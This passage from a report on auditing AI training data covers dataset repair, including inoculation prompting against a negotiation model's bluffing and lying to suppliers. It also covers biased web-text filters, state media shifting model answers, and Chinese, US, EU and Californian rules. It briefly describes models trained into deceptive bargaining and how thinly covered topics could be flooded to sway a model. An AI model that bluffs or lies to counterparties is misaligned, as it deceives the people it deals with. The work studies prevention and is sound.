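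Rewriting responses keeps a dataset's subject matter but changes the values it teaches. In a negotiation dataset, a writer could keep every supplier and price but replace the bluffs with honest arguments. The planted traits show that rewriting a small share of responses can change a model, but those rewrites introduced problems, and repairing a flawed dataset may be harder. For preference data, swapping the chosen and rejected labels takes less work than rewriting. *Value Drifts* shows that swapping can have a strong effect when the two responses really disagree. If both responses are bad, swapping the labels only changes which bad response the model learns to prefer.

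Rebalancing leaves the problem examples in place and adds better ones. The Islamic-ethics data and the safety examples that Minder and colleagues mixed into their chemistry data both suggest that a small addition can have a noticeable effect, even among millions of other examples. Rebalancing carries the same risk as partial removal, so the added examples should cover the situations in which the problem examples occur.

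The developer can also leave the responses unchanged and add context that explains them, a method called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer includes an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction before anyone uses the model. Suppose a model would give a bluffing response a probability of 2 percent by default, but 60 percent when told to play a ruthless trader in a game. The training loss for that response is −ln 0.02 = 3.9 without the instruction and −ln 0.6 = 0.5 with it. The model needs to change much less to fit the response when the instruction is present, so training pushes it less towards bluffing in general.

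In the tests with planted traits, this and two methods that change the training process itself worked more consistently than removing tokens. One of the two pushes the model's activations towards the unwanted trait during training, so that the model does not need to learn it. The other changes the reward from r to r − λs, where s measures how strongly a response shows the trait and λ sets the size of the penalty. All of these require the developer to know which trait to suppress.

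However, added context does not always prevent misbehavior. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching still misbehaved when a question resembled the training requests. A developer who uses inoculation should therefore test the finished model both without the training instruction and with harmless instructions that resemble it.

For a dataset like Anthropic's business training, the developer would also have to check that the repaired data still teaches the business skill. The developer could train a copy of the model on each repaired version, run every copy through the same simulated business, and count the lies it tells suppliers and the money it makes. Because a model can become honest and still be easy to cheat, a separate test could send each copy offers from scammers.

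## Whose views data filters remove

Developers filter web text to remove pornography, abuse and bad writing. These filters can remove far more of one group's writing than another's, even if their designers never had the group in mind. Researchers have measured this by dialect, region, occupation and the people a text mentions. These are indirect signs of whose views a corpus contains, since people who share a dialect may hold different views.

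Most corpora pass through several filters. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes the steps behind FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens of web text. FineWeb's developers removed sites on a blocklist of adult addresses, then pages that scored below 0.65 on a test for English, then pages that broke rules about repetition and other signs of low quality. To make FineWeb-Edu, they added a classifier for educational value, which kept 1.3 trillion tokens.

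### Word blocklists

A blocklist filter deletes every document that contains a word on its list. The best-studied blocklist is the one used to filter C4, a 2019 web corpus. The list began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, and it includes ordinary words such as "sex".

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million documents (8 percent) but 21 percent of the tokens. The removed documents were longer, averaging about 1,400 tokens compared with about 430 for the rest, probably in part because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

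The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, containing 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. The blocklist was more likely to remove documents containing words for sexual orientations than documents containing words for races and ethnicities. The team read a sample of removed documents and judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the removals in that sample fitted the blocklist's purpose, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage, which are the kind of normative text that values auditors look for.

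Dodge and colleagues also assigned each document a dialect, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data about where the writers lived. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English.

But the dialect labels are unreliable. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers to check C4 texts the same model had labelled as African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the texts the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in only 23 percent of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true removal rate for African American English could therefore be higher or lower than 42 percent.

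The blocklist also explains only part of the dialect's rarity. Deas and colleagues found that documents with this label made up 0.11 percent of C4 without the blocklist and 0.07 percent with it. The dialect was already very rare before the blocklist ran, either because earlier filters had removed it or because the web crawl had collected little of it.

### How unequal removal changes a corpus

Suppose a corpus of 1,000 documents has 950 by one group and 50 by another. A filter removes 6 percent of the first group's documents and 42 percent of the second's, which leaves 893 and 29. The second group's share falls from 5 percent to 29/922, or about 3.1 percent. In general, if a group has a share s of the corpus and loses a fraction r of its documents, while everyone else loses a fraction R, its new share is

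s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)(1 − R)].

The filter removed 7.8 percent of the documents overall, but a developer who publishes only that figure does not reveal the difference between the groups. A second filter with the same removal rates, working independently of the first, would compound the effect and reduce the smaller group's share to 2.0 percent.

A value profile of the whole corpus can also fail to show the change. Suppose 60 percent of the smaller group's documents and 20 percent of the larger group's express a duty to support one's extended family, so that 22 percent of the corpus expresses this value before filtering. If, within each group, the filter removes documents regardless of whether they express the value, the share falls only to 21.3 percent, even though the corpus has lost 42 percent of the smaller group's documents.

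### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. It gives new text a probability of being toxic, and the developer removes text that scores above a chosen threshold. The Allen Institute for AI used such a classifier for Dolma, the corpus behind its first Olmo models. Unlike a blocklist, a classifier can consider several words together, so a document is not necessarily removed for one rude word. But if a word appears mostly as an insult in the labelled comments, the classifier will probably treat it as one even when people use it affectionately about themselves.

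*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) tested toxicity classifiers on 3,405 sentences containing queer slang, taken from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, all of which annotators had judged harmless. Dolma's classifier labelled 7.8 percent of them toxic, and another classifier, HateBERT, labelled 31.2 percent. Reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some drag slang, such as "throw shade", also scored high. *SLAyiNG* does not report how often the classifiers flag similar sentences without slang, so these rates alone can't show how much of the error is specific to queer speech. The fourfold difference between the two classifiers does show that the choice of classifier matters a great deal.

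Some filtering errors have nothing to do with slang. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about scraping a wart to examine the blood clots inside. Dolma's classifier flagged it, but an annotator wanted to keep it because people with warts might need the information.

### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier scores a document by how closely it resembles text that the developer already considers good. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one OpenAI used for GPT-3:

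1. They took 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. These were the "high quality" examples.
2. They took 240 million words of unfiltered web text as the "low quality" examples.
3. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart from the words and short phrases in each document.
4. They used the classifier's probability that a new document belongs to the first set as its quality score.

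No one judges whether a particular web page is well written or true. The standard comes entirely from the reference texts, and so from the people who wrote or chose them. In 2016, for example, 71 percent of Reddit's users were men, and 43 percent called themselves liberal and 19 percent conservative.

Gururangan and colleagues applied the classifier to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Schools scored higher if they were large or in urban areas with expensive homes and many college graduates. Each effect was modest, but together they add up. Doubling local home values, for instance, went with a one-percentage-point rise in the average score. One school might be in an entirely rural county where 10 percent of local adults have a degree, and another in an entirely urban county where 60 percent do. If the second school also has four times as many students and nearby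 homes cost four times as much, the researchers' model predicts that it will score about 13 points higher. The classifier was not simply detecting wealth, since these factors explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools and public schools scored slightly higher than private ones.

Subject and style had larger effects. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and presidential politics scored about 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points, which puts personal testimony at a disadvantage. The score didn't track accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same.

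In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of writers. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted what the owners said about their work and location, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. When they removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, a classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit removed 31 percent of home inspectors' pages, three times the average. When they kept only the highest-scoring tenth, the same classifier kept 43 percent of game developers' pages. A classifier trained on Wikipedia gave high scores to the pages of composers and sopranos, and low scores to those of wedding planners and people who described themselves as "mama".

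The filters did not always favour the powerful. Individuals scored higher than organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. Pages by people in prestigious occupations scored slightly higher, while a country's economic output made no clear difference.

One language filter removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, even though all the pages had already passed a basic test for English. Some of the removed pages contained a second language, and others were in English but full of local names that the software misidentified. Asian pages had the lowest scores on every language filter even after the researchers accounted for topic and length.

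### What recent studies find

Running many filters on the same text gives stronger evidence about current practice. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) identified about 128,000 mentions of named people in each of five samples of recent web text and applied seven filters. The table shows the percentage of mentions removed, for six of the seven filters. "Post-colonial" is the researchers' term for people from formerly colonised countries and for related minorities in the West, such as African Americans.

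| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| List of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier, Reddit links | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

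The blocklist and Dolma's classifier removed women's names at a higher rate than men's, and the quality classifiers did the opposite. Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise the harm to women, but the quality classifiers changed the balance more. Women account for 21.5 percent of mentions before filtering and, by the table's figures, 21.2 percent after the blocklist and 24.7 percent after the classifier based on Reddit links. Part of the blocklist's effect is intentional. Among the Western women whose names the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor.

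The slur list illustrates how crude matching can be. One of its five most frequent matches was "married to".

Stranisci and colleagues examined mentions of transgender people and other groups in 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's blocklist, one of the four, had flagged 77 percent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. Because the sample leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, these percentages don't measure how likely a mention of either group is to be removed.

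Deas and colleagues ran 16 newer language, toxicity and quality filters on web text, and 13 scored African American English lower than mainstream White English. They also measured how much of 12 corpora was in African American English. The share was about 0.03 percent in FineWeb and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, a roughly thirtyfold drop after the step that selects educational pages. C4's blocklist reduced the share by about a third. Some of the lost documents were surely lists of search terms, but a filter for educational writing will also remove most everyday conversation, whatever the topic.

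FineWeb-Edu's developers had the language model Llama 3 rate pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on those ratings instead of using Wikipedia as the reference. This makes the standard explicit, but it still depends on one model's judgment of what is educational.

### What filtering gains and what it costs

The main argument for these filters is that they remove harmful material, including material that harms the groups in question. The native speakers of African American English who worked with Deas and colleagues judged that C4's blocklist had removed many texts that were inappropriate for a model to imitate or that reinforced stereotypes. They also rated 29 percent of the texts that passed the blocklist as inappropriate and 25 percent as stereotyping, though they often disagreed about which ones. Of the texts that passed and had features of the dialect, they thought 51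 percent were probably not by native speakers. Some were corporate social media posts imitating it. Dropping the blocklist would therefore bring back caricatures of the dialect as well as authentic examples.

Removing toxic text also makes models less likely to produce it. The drawbacks, described in the section on pretraining, include lower test scores and sometimes a model that is less safe or harder to detoxify later. Stranisci and Hardmeier note that models trained on filtered text also become worse at recognising toxic text.

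Quality filters improve models' test results. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes this to the bad text they remove, not to how closely the remaining text resembles the reference text. But the improvement depends on the test. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on DCLM, a filtered corpus with more conversational writing. FineWeb-Edu gave better results on school and science questions, and DCLM on two tests of common sense. *Gaperon* (2025) likewise describes FineWeb-Edu as partly biased towards subjects that popular benchmarks cover. A developer who chooses filters by those benchmarks will tend to keep academic prose.

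Quality filters are a poor substitute for safety filters. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the classifier based on Reddit links kept 55 percent of all sentences but 69 percent of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful, so the share of flagged sentences rose by about a quarter. The developers of the open model Apertus nevertheless relied on quality filtering to some extent. According to *Apertus* (2025), they did not apply their toxicity filter to FineWeb-Edu because they considered it already filtered. The educational-value classifier behind FineWeb-Edu may remove more toxic text than one based on Reddit links, but that needs checking.

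Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5 percent of those that a safety filter had flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate the error rate in ordinary use. The students' agreement with each other was moderate (kappa 0.46). Still, they gave some reasons that filtering can't take into account, such as the loss of a political viewpoint or of someone's first-hand story.

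Evidence on queer slang suggests that adding well-chosen text may work better than relaxing a filter. Veloso and colleagues compared small models trained on 25 different corpora. Models that predicted queer slang better tended to show slightly more bias against queer people, but the correlation was weak and could be due to chance (−0.34, p = 0.09). The researchers suspect that much of the relevant text in those corpora is hostile or written by outsiders. When they trained a model further on their own harmless sentences, its bias score fell for every group they tested.

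### Profiling a corpus before and after each filter

An auditor can find out what a filter does by comparing the corpus before and after filtering. This requires the developer to keep the removed documents, or at least a random sample of them. Few outsiders can make this comparison now. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers do not release the code for their filters.

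The auditor first draws a sample from the unfiltered text and labels each document by group and by value. The auditor should stratify the sample by group, because 10,000 random documents from C4 would include only about 11 in African American English. A classifier can find likely documents, and people can then check the labels. With 400 documents per group, removal rates of 42 and 6 percent would have margins of error of about five and two percentage points. For regions, the auditor could start from *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), which adds labels for region and cultural topic to FineWeb. The paper found that some regions have more than 100 times as much text on these topics as others.

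The labels have to distinguish text by members of a group from text about them. Dialect and "about" pages give some evidence of who wrote a text, but the mention of a woman in a news story does not.

Next, the auditor runs every filter on every sampled document, including those that an earlier filter would have removed. This shows what each filter does alone as well as in sequence. The auditor should break down the removal rates by value within each group. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 documents in favour of same-sex marriage and 1,000 against, and a blocklist removes 12 percent of the first set and 7 percent of the second. The sample's stance score on the issue, calculated as before, moves from 0 to −0.03. The shift is small, but a developer who wanted only to remove pornography would not have intended it.

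Finally, people have to read some of what the filter removed, because a high removal rate may be justified. Say a filter removes 42 of 100 documents by one group and 6 of 100 by another. Readers decide that 30 of the 42 and 4 of the 6 were harmful, and find nothing harmful among the documents the filter kept. The filter has then removed 12 of the first group's 70 harmless documents (17 percent) and 2 of the second group's 96 (2 percent). The gap is smaller than the raw rates suggested, but harmless writing by the first group is still eight times as likely to disappear. The readers should include members of the groups concerned, who are more likely to recognise a reclaimed word or a fake dialect. (Who should then choose the filter is a question for the next section.)

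If the removed documents show a clear pattern, a small change to the filter may be enough. For example, a developer who finds medical pages and marriage debates among them could delete "sex" from the blocklist, run a classifier on the restored pages, and repeat the comparison.

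## Who sets the standard for a curated dataset

An audit can show that a filter removes 12 percent of the arguments for a policy and 7 percent of those against it, but someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable. At most companies a small team of curators decides, and outsiders rarely learn who they are or what they were trying to achieve. Critics fear that such teams will impose narrow views on everyone who uses the model, while defenders reply that anyone who builds a dataset has to make these choices.

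### Whether a dataset can be neutral

Even if a developer leaves the data alone to avoid imposing views, the text still reflects whoever publishes the most. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared 189 million Chinese-language documents from CulturaX, an open training dataset based on Common Crawl, with about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping.

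About 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents (1.64 percent) shared long sequences of words with this state-coordinated news, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. This could happen without CulturaX's developers favouring the Chinese government, because state-owned outlets often let anyone read their articles for free, while many independent publishers have made theirs harder to access. Removing the official sites would not help much, because only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. The rest were copies and excerpts elsewhere on the web.

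To test whether such text affects a model, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese. They used three sets of documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on the same topics and dates, and random documents from the rest of CulturaX. Each version then received standard fine-tuning in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80 percent of the time.

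All three sets made the answers more favourable, so part of the change came from training on Chinese text of any kind. But scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news about the same events, so the scripts probably mattered too. After 64,000 documents, answers from the version trained on random web text still described China as an autocracy, while answers from the version trained on scripted news described it as a democracy. Unlike the experiments described earlier, this one shows that ordinary political writing can shift a model's answers in a way that survives fine-tuning, at least in a language in which the model was barely proficient. A few thousand articles would probably have much less effect in English.

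Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose each version about equally often. A comparison of 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language, also found that models' answers in that language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of state media, since ordinary people who write in Chinese may also think better of China's government than people who write in English. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone.

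In *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, Zuckerman quotes Hannah Waight, who rejects the idea that AI "learns from the internet in some neutral way". A developer who doesn't curate training data is therefore still choosing to favour whoever publishes the most freely available text.

This argument shows that a dataset can't be neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular intervention. One team's changes can all push a dataset in the same direction, unlike the accidental biases of millions of writers, which vary widely. Curators can also explain and defend the changes they make deliberately, which is a good reason to insist that they do.

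### The reach of a few curators

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. Chatbot users can't see which documents a curator deleted from the training data, whereas newspaper readers can see what an editor selected and buy a different paper.

Laukkonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, want AI to support human flourishing. They warn that such a project becomes paternalistic if a model has hidden norms and pushes users towards a limited set of values for their own good. They distinguish guidance a user has consented to from goals experts impose.

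Curators can impose narrow views without meaning to. Suppose five colleagues from similar backgrounds all regard arranged marriage as abuse and remove forum posts that defend it. A woman whose parents want to introduce her to a family friend's son might then get advice that treats the introduction as an emergency. Forced marriage is abuse, and a model needs to recognise it, but the filter would also have removed the posts in which people explain how arranged marriage differs from forced marriage.

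Another reply, that users who dislike one model can switch to another, works only if the models differ, and developers draw on similar web text. The political stances of four open corpora were almost identical in the comparison described earlier. Suppose each of three chatbots has a 20 percent chance of leaving out an important argument. If the omissions are independent, someone who asks all three will miss the argument 0.8 percent of the time. If the three always leave it out together because they learned from the same text, the figure is 20 percent, and their agreement will make the answer look more reliable than it is.

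People other than the curators of training data also have this power. As Waight and colleagues note, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has acknowledged that a change to the response software of its chatbot Grok steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic. A company can therefore change what a model says to millions of people without altering its training data, and an audit of the data would not detect the change.

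### China's standard for training data

China has written political values into detailed rules for training data. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect in November 2025 and mainly concerns public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people.

The standard lists 29 kinds of "illegal and unhealthy" content under four headings: violations of socialist core values, discrimination, commercial violations, and violations of other people's rights. The first heading covers terrorism and pornography, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and content that harms the national image. Providers have to filter all their training data for such content and meet these thresholds:

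| What the provider checks | Amount | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | A random sample of unspecified size | Reject the source if more than 5% is illegal or unhealthy |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

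The thresholds match those in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which TC260, a national cybersecurity committee, published in February 2024. That version also barred providers from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, but the training-data section of the 2025 standard omits this clause. The newer standard keeps the 5 percent rule among its requirements and moves the other two tests to an appendix of reference methods. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete fiercely.

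The 5 percent rule excludes whole sources, so it removes much more acceptable material than filtering individual documents would. If an assessor decides that 6 percent of a foreign newspaper's articles harm China's image, the provider can't use the other 94 percent either, including the science and sports pages. When the sample is small, luck partly determines the result. If 4 percent of a newspaper's articles break the rules and the assessor reads a sample of 100, there is a 21 percent chance that the assessor will find more than five violations and reject the newspaper.

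The software test, by contrast, may be too easy. A provider who filters the data with a classifier and then tests it with the same classifier will score 100 percent, however much the classifier misses. The manual check is better evidence. With 4,000 items and a pass rate of 96 percent, its margin of error is only 0.6 percentage points.

Some of the rules would be uncontroversial in many countries, such as those on discrimination by sex, age and health, and the requirement that providers get people's consent to train on their personal information. Models must also answer any question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to draw out banned content. The appendix of reference methods describes a bank of at least 500 test questions that a model should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system and history, so refusing to discuss politics at all would count against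 a model. But the standard also asks providers to bring answers closer to "mainstream perception", which leaves less room for dissenting views. The filtering rules probably also tilt the data toward official accounts, because they remove criticism and leave in the state media that is abundant online.

The rules on record-keeping are close to what an independent auditor would want. A draft of a companion standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), required providers to label every sample with its source, such as a web address, and record the result of every risk check. CSET notes that safety in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Good documentation lets people check whether a provider applied a standard correctly, but it doesn't make the standard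 fair.

### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

In June 2025, Elon Musk announced on X that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. He complained that other models learned from too much uncorrected garbage. He also asked X users to send in "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant politically incorrect but true statements.

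Parts of this plan are ordinary. Other developers also use models to rewrite training text, as the midtraining data for Olmo 3 shows, and correcting a wrong date harms nobody. The hard part is deciding what counts as an error. Suppose Grok rewrites a union's, an employer's and a police force's accounts of a violent strike. It could correct the number of people injured in all three, but it would also have to decide which of them was wrong about who started the violence. A model trained on the rewritten versions might learn a single account, with no sign of the disagreement it could have learned about from the originals.

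Rewriting is harder to audit than filtering. An auditor can check filtering by reading a sample of the deleted documents, but to check a rewritten corpus, the auditor has to compare each new version with its original. xAI would need to keep both versions and let outsiders see them.

### Ideological neutrality in US government contracts

The US government has used its buying power instead of regulating training data directly. President Donald Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) directed agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

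Trump's order applies only to federal purchases, and he wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. But the government buys so much that the policy could affect the whole industry, according to Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025).

Because the rule includes the word "intentionally", a quality filter that happens to remove more conservative than liberal writing, or the reverse, would not obviously break it. The rule also exempts judgements that users can see, so a developer may keep a partisan judgement by disclosing it.

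The order's only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and it lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts DEI incorporates. The order's supporters can point to real failures, such as an image model that changed the race of historical figures. But a nervous contractor might remove all text that discusses systemic racism. The model would then have less information about a political dispute, which would make it less neutral.

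In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which restates the neutrality principle without the reference to DEI. The guidance requires agencies to request basic documents, such as a summary of the model or its data and the developer's acceptable-use policy. Agencies may also ask how training affected factual accuracy, what the safety filters block, how the model did on tests of bias, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. The answer to the last question could reveal the influence of China's standard. None of the listed documents has to include a value profile of the training data. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

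Agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, drafted a clause based on the two principles. Technology companies objected, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final version largely drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to train models that are accurate and objective, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

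A day later, the Pentagon issued contract templates based on the original principles. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the accompanying memo describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory. A company that sells one model to both customers must therefore satisfy two versions of neutrality.

### What Europe and California make developers disclose

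The European Union and California require developers to describe their training data, but neither sets a standard for the values it should contain.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, developers name their main datasets, list the web domains that supplied the most text (the top 10 percent, or fewer for small companies), and describe how they respect copyright and remove illegal content. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

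An auditor could use the list of domains to see whether a developer relied heavily on state news sites. But most of the state-coordinated text in CulturaX came from other sites, so the list would reveal only a small part of it.

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required AI developers to provide a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. xAI sued, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company has appealed.

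The first disclosures have been vague, as Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. OpenAI's lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, a description that would fit almost any large model. Orr's more important criticism is that longer lists would not solve the problem, because people cannot challenge a developer's decision without knowing the reasons for it. For example, nobody outside the companies knows how they program their web crawlers to select pages, and research suggests that crawlers can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites.

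Besides data sources, AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the intended purpose of any cleaning or modification. But "to improve quality" would probably satisfy this requirement, and that phrase could describe either removing spam or filtering out most everyday conversation.

Orr points out that dataset documentation often turns a messy process into a tidy story after the fact. If companies had to give longer explanations, their lawyers could do the same with the reasons. Dated notes that the curators wrote at the time, including the options they rejected, would be more convincing than a justification written after training.

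### Safeguards and their weaknesses

An auditor can apply several value schemes to the same sample, such as moral foundations, Schwartz's values and a set of political positions, so that a gap in one scheme doesn't hide a whole subject. But more schemes produce more results to choose from. If an auditor tests 30 values that are all in balance, and each test has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79 percent. A company that wants to look good, or a critic who wants a scandal, can then publicise whichever result suits them. Naming the schemes before labelling starts and publishing every result would limit this selective reporting.

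Annotators from different groups could notice things that one team would miss. China's standard instead requires annotators to pass an assessment on laws and labelling rules before they can work. This probably increases agreement, but it also gives everyone the same blind spots. A mixed panel has the weakness that someone must choose which groups to include. Twenty Catholics can't represent a billion, and a panel that represents a country's regions may still leave out its religious minorities. Annotators can also disagree indefinitely about whether a text is insulting, and their labels don't determine whether the developer should remove it.

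Outside auditors have less reason than a developer to hide embarrassing results. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) propose that researchers ask models the same political questions every day or week and save the answers, because companies change their models without notice and researchers can't go back and test earlier versions. They cite a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans said they got news from AI at least occasionally.

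Auditors can monitor a model's answers without permission to read its training data, but this can't show where a bias comes from. As Klonick and DiResta (2026) explain in *Invisible Source Skew*, what a model learned in training may differ from what it looks up while answering. An auditor who wants to examine the data usually depends on the developer for access, and perhaps for payment. If a government appoints the auditor instead, it can use the audit to enforce its own politics. The GSA clause, for example, lets the government test for bias and for any "other factors" it chooses.

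Separate models for separate communities would avoid the need for one standard. Laukkonen and colleagues favour community customisation and many legitimate centres of oversight, and the Islamic-ethics dataset described earlier shows that a small team of scholars can build data for one tradition. But a community's leaders may not represent its dissenters. A gay teenager in a conservative religious town might be worse off with a model approved by the town's elders. A government could also present its censorship rules as its community's values. If individual users can choose a different model without penalty, a community's standard is much less of a threat. Even then, the models may not differ as much as people expect, because communities will usually fine-tune a base model whose pretraining data someone else chose.

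Finally, a developer could publish the value profile without changing the data. Nobody would impose a correction, and other developers could decide for themselves whether to use the dataset. The main objection is that this leaves users to deal with the existing bias. A voter who asks a chatbot about a tax is unlikely to look up the stance scores of its pretraining corpus, and wouldn't know how to adjust for them.

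A published profile can also help a manipulator. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they produce a lot of text, repeat the same phrases and use a language that is rare in the training data. A profile would show where the dataset has few documents. Suppose it contains 400 documents about a policy in a small language, half for and half against. Adding 400 supportive documents moves its stance score from 0 to 0.5. If the dataset already contained 40,000 evenly split documents about the policy, the same addition would move the score by only 0.01.

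Publishing profiles has a real drawback, but keeping them secret would mostly protect those who already have influence. Governments filled the web with their own text without needing a profile, and Waight and colleagues believe the effect on models has so far been unintentional. Independent researchers can't detect the problem without the data or a description of it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the overall profile and show the details of thinly covered subjects only to outside auditors.

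The right combination depends on the dataset. A charity that fine-tunes an assistant for its own staff can openly adopt a narrow standard, because staff know whose assistant it is. The developer of a general chatbot has a much weaker claim to choose values for its users, so it should use mixed annotators and outside auditors, and record a specific reason for every change that shifts the balance of opinion in the data.

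### What a good audit report contains

Suppose a company plans to fine-tune a homework assistant on 60,000 example responses and commissions an audit first. The report should contain:

1. The purpose and the sponsor. Readers need to know who paid for the audit, who chose the auditor and what decision it will inform. Here the company wants to know whether the assistant will tell pupils to defer to teachers too readily.
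2. The dataset. This includes the exact version, the training stage, the source of each part, the languages, and any filtering, rewriting or repetition that has already taken place. If another model wrote the responses, the report names it.
3. The value schemes. The auditor explains why they suit a homework assistant, when they were chosen and what they leave out.
4. The sample. The report states the unit, how the auditor drew the sample, its size and any weighting. For this audit, the auditor draws 2,000 responses at random.
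5. The codebook. It includes hard cases, and separates responses that endorse a value from those that report or merely mention it.
6. The labellers. The report describes their relevant backgrounds, gives their agreement for each value and keeps the results of different groups separate.
7. The errors of any automatic labeller. The report names the model and gives its prompt. It gives recall and false-positive rates measured on documents from this dataset, including ordinary ones that express no value, and shows the results before and after correction.
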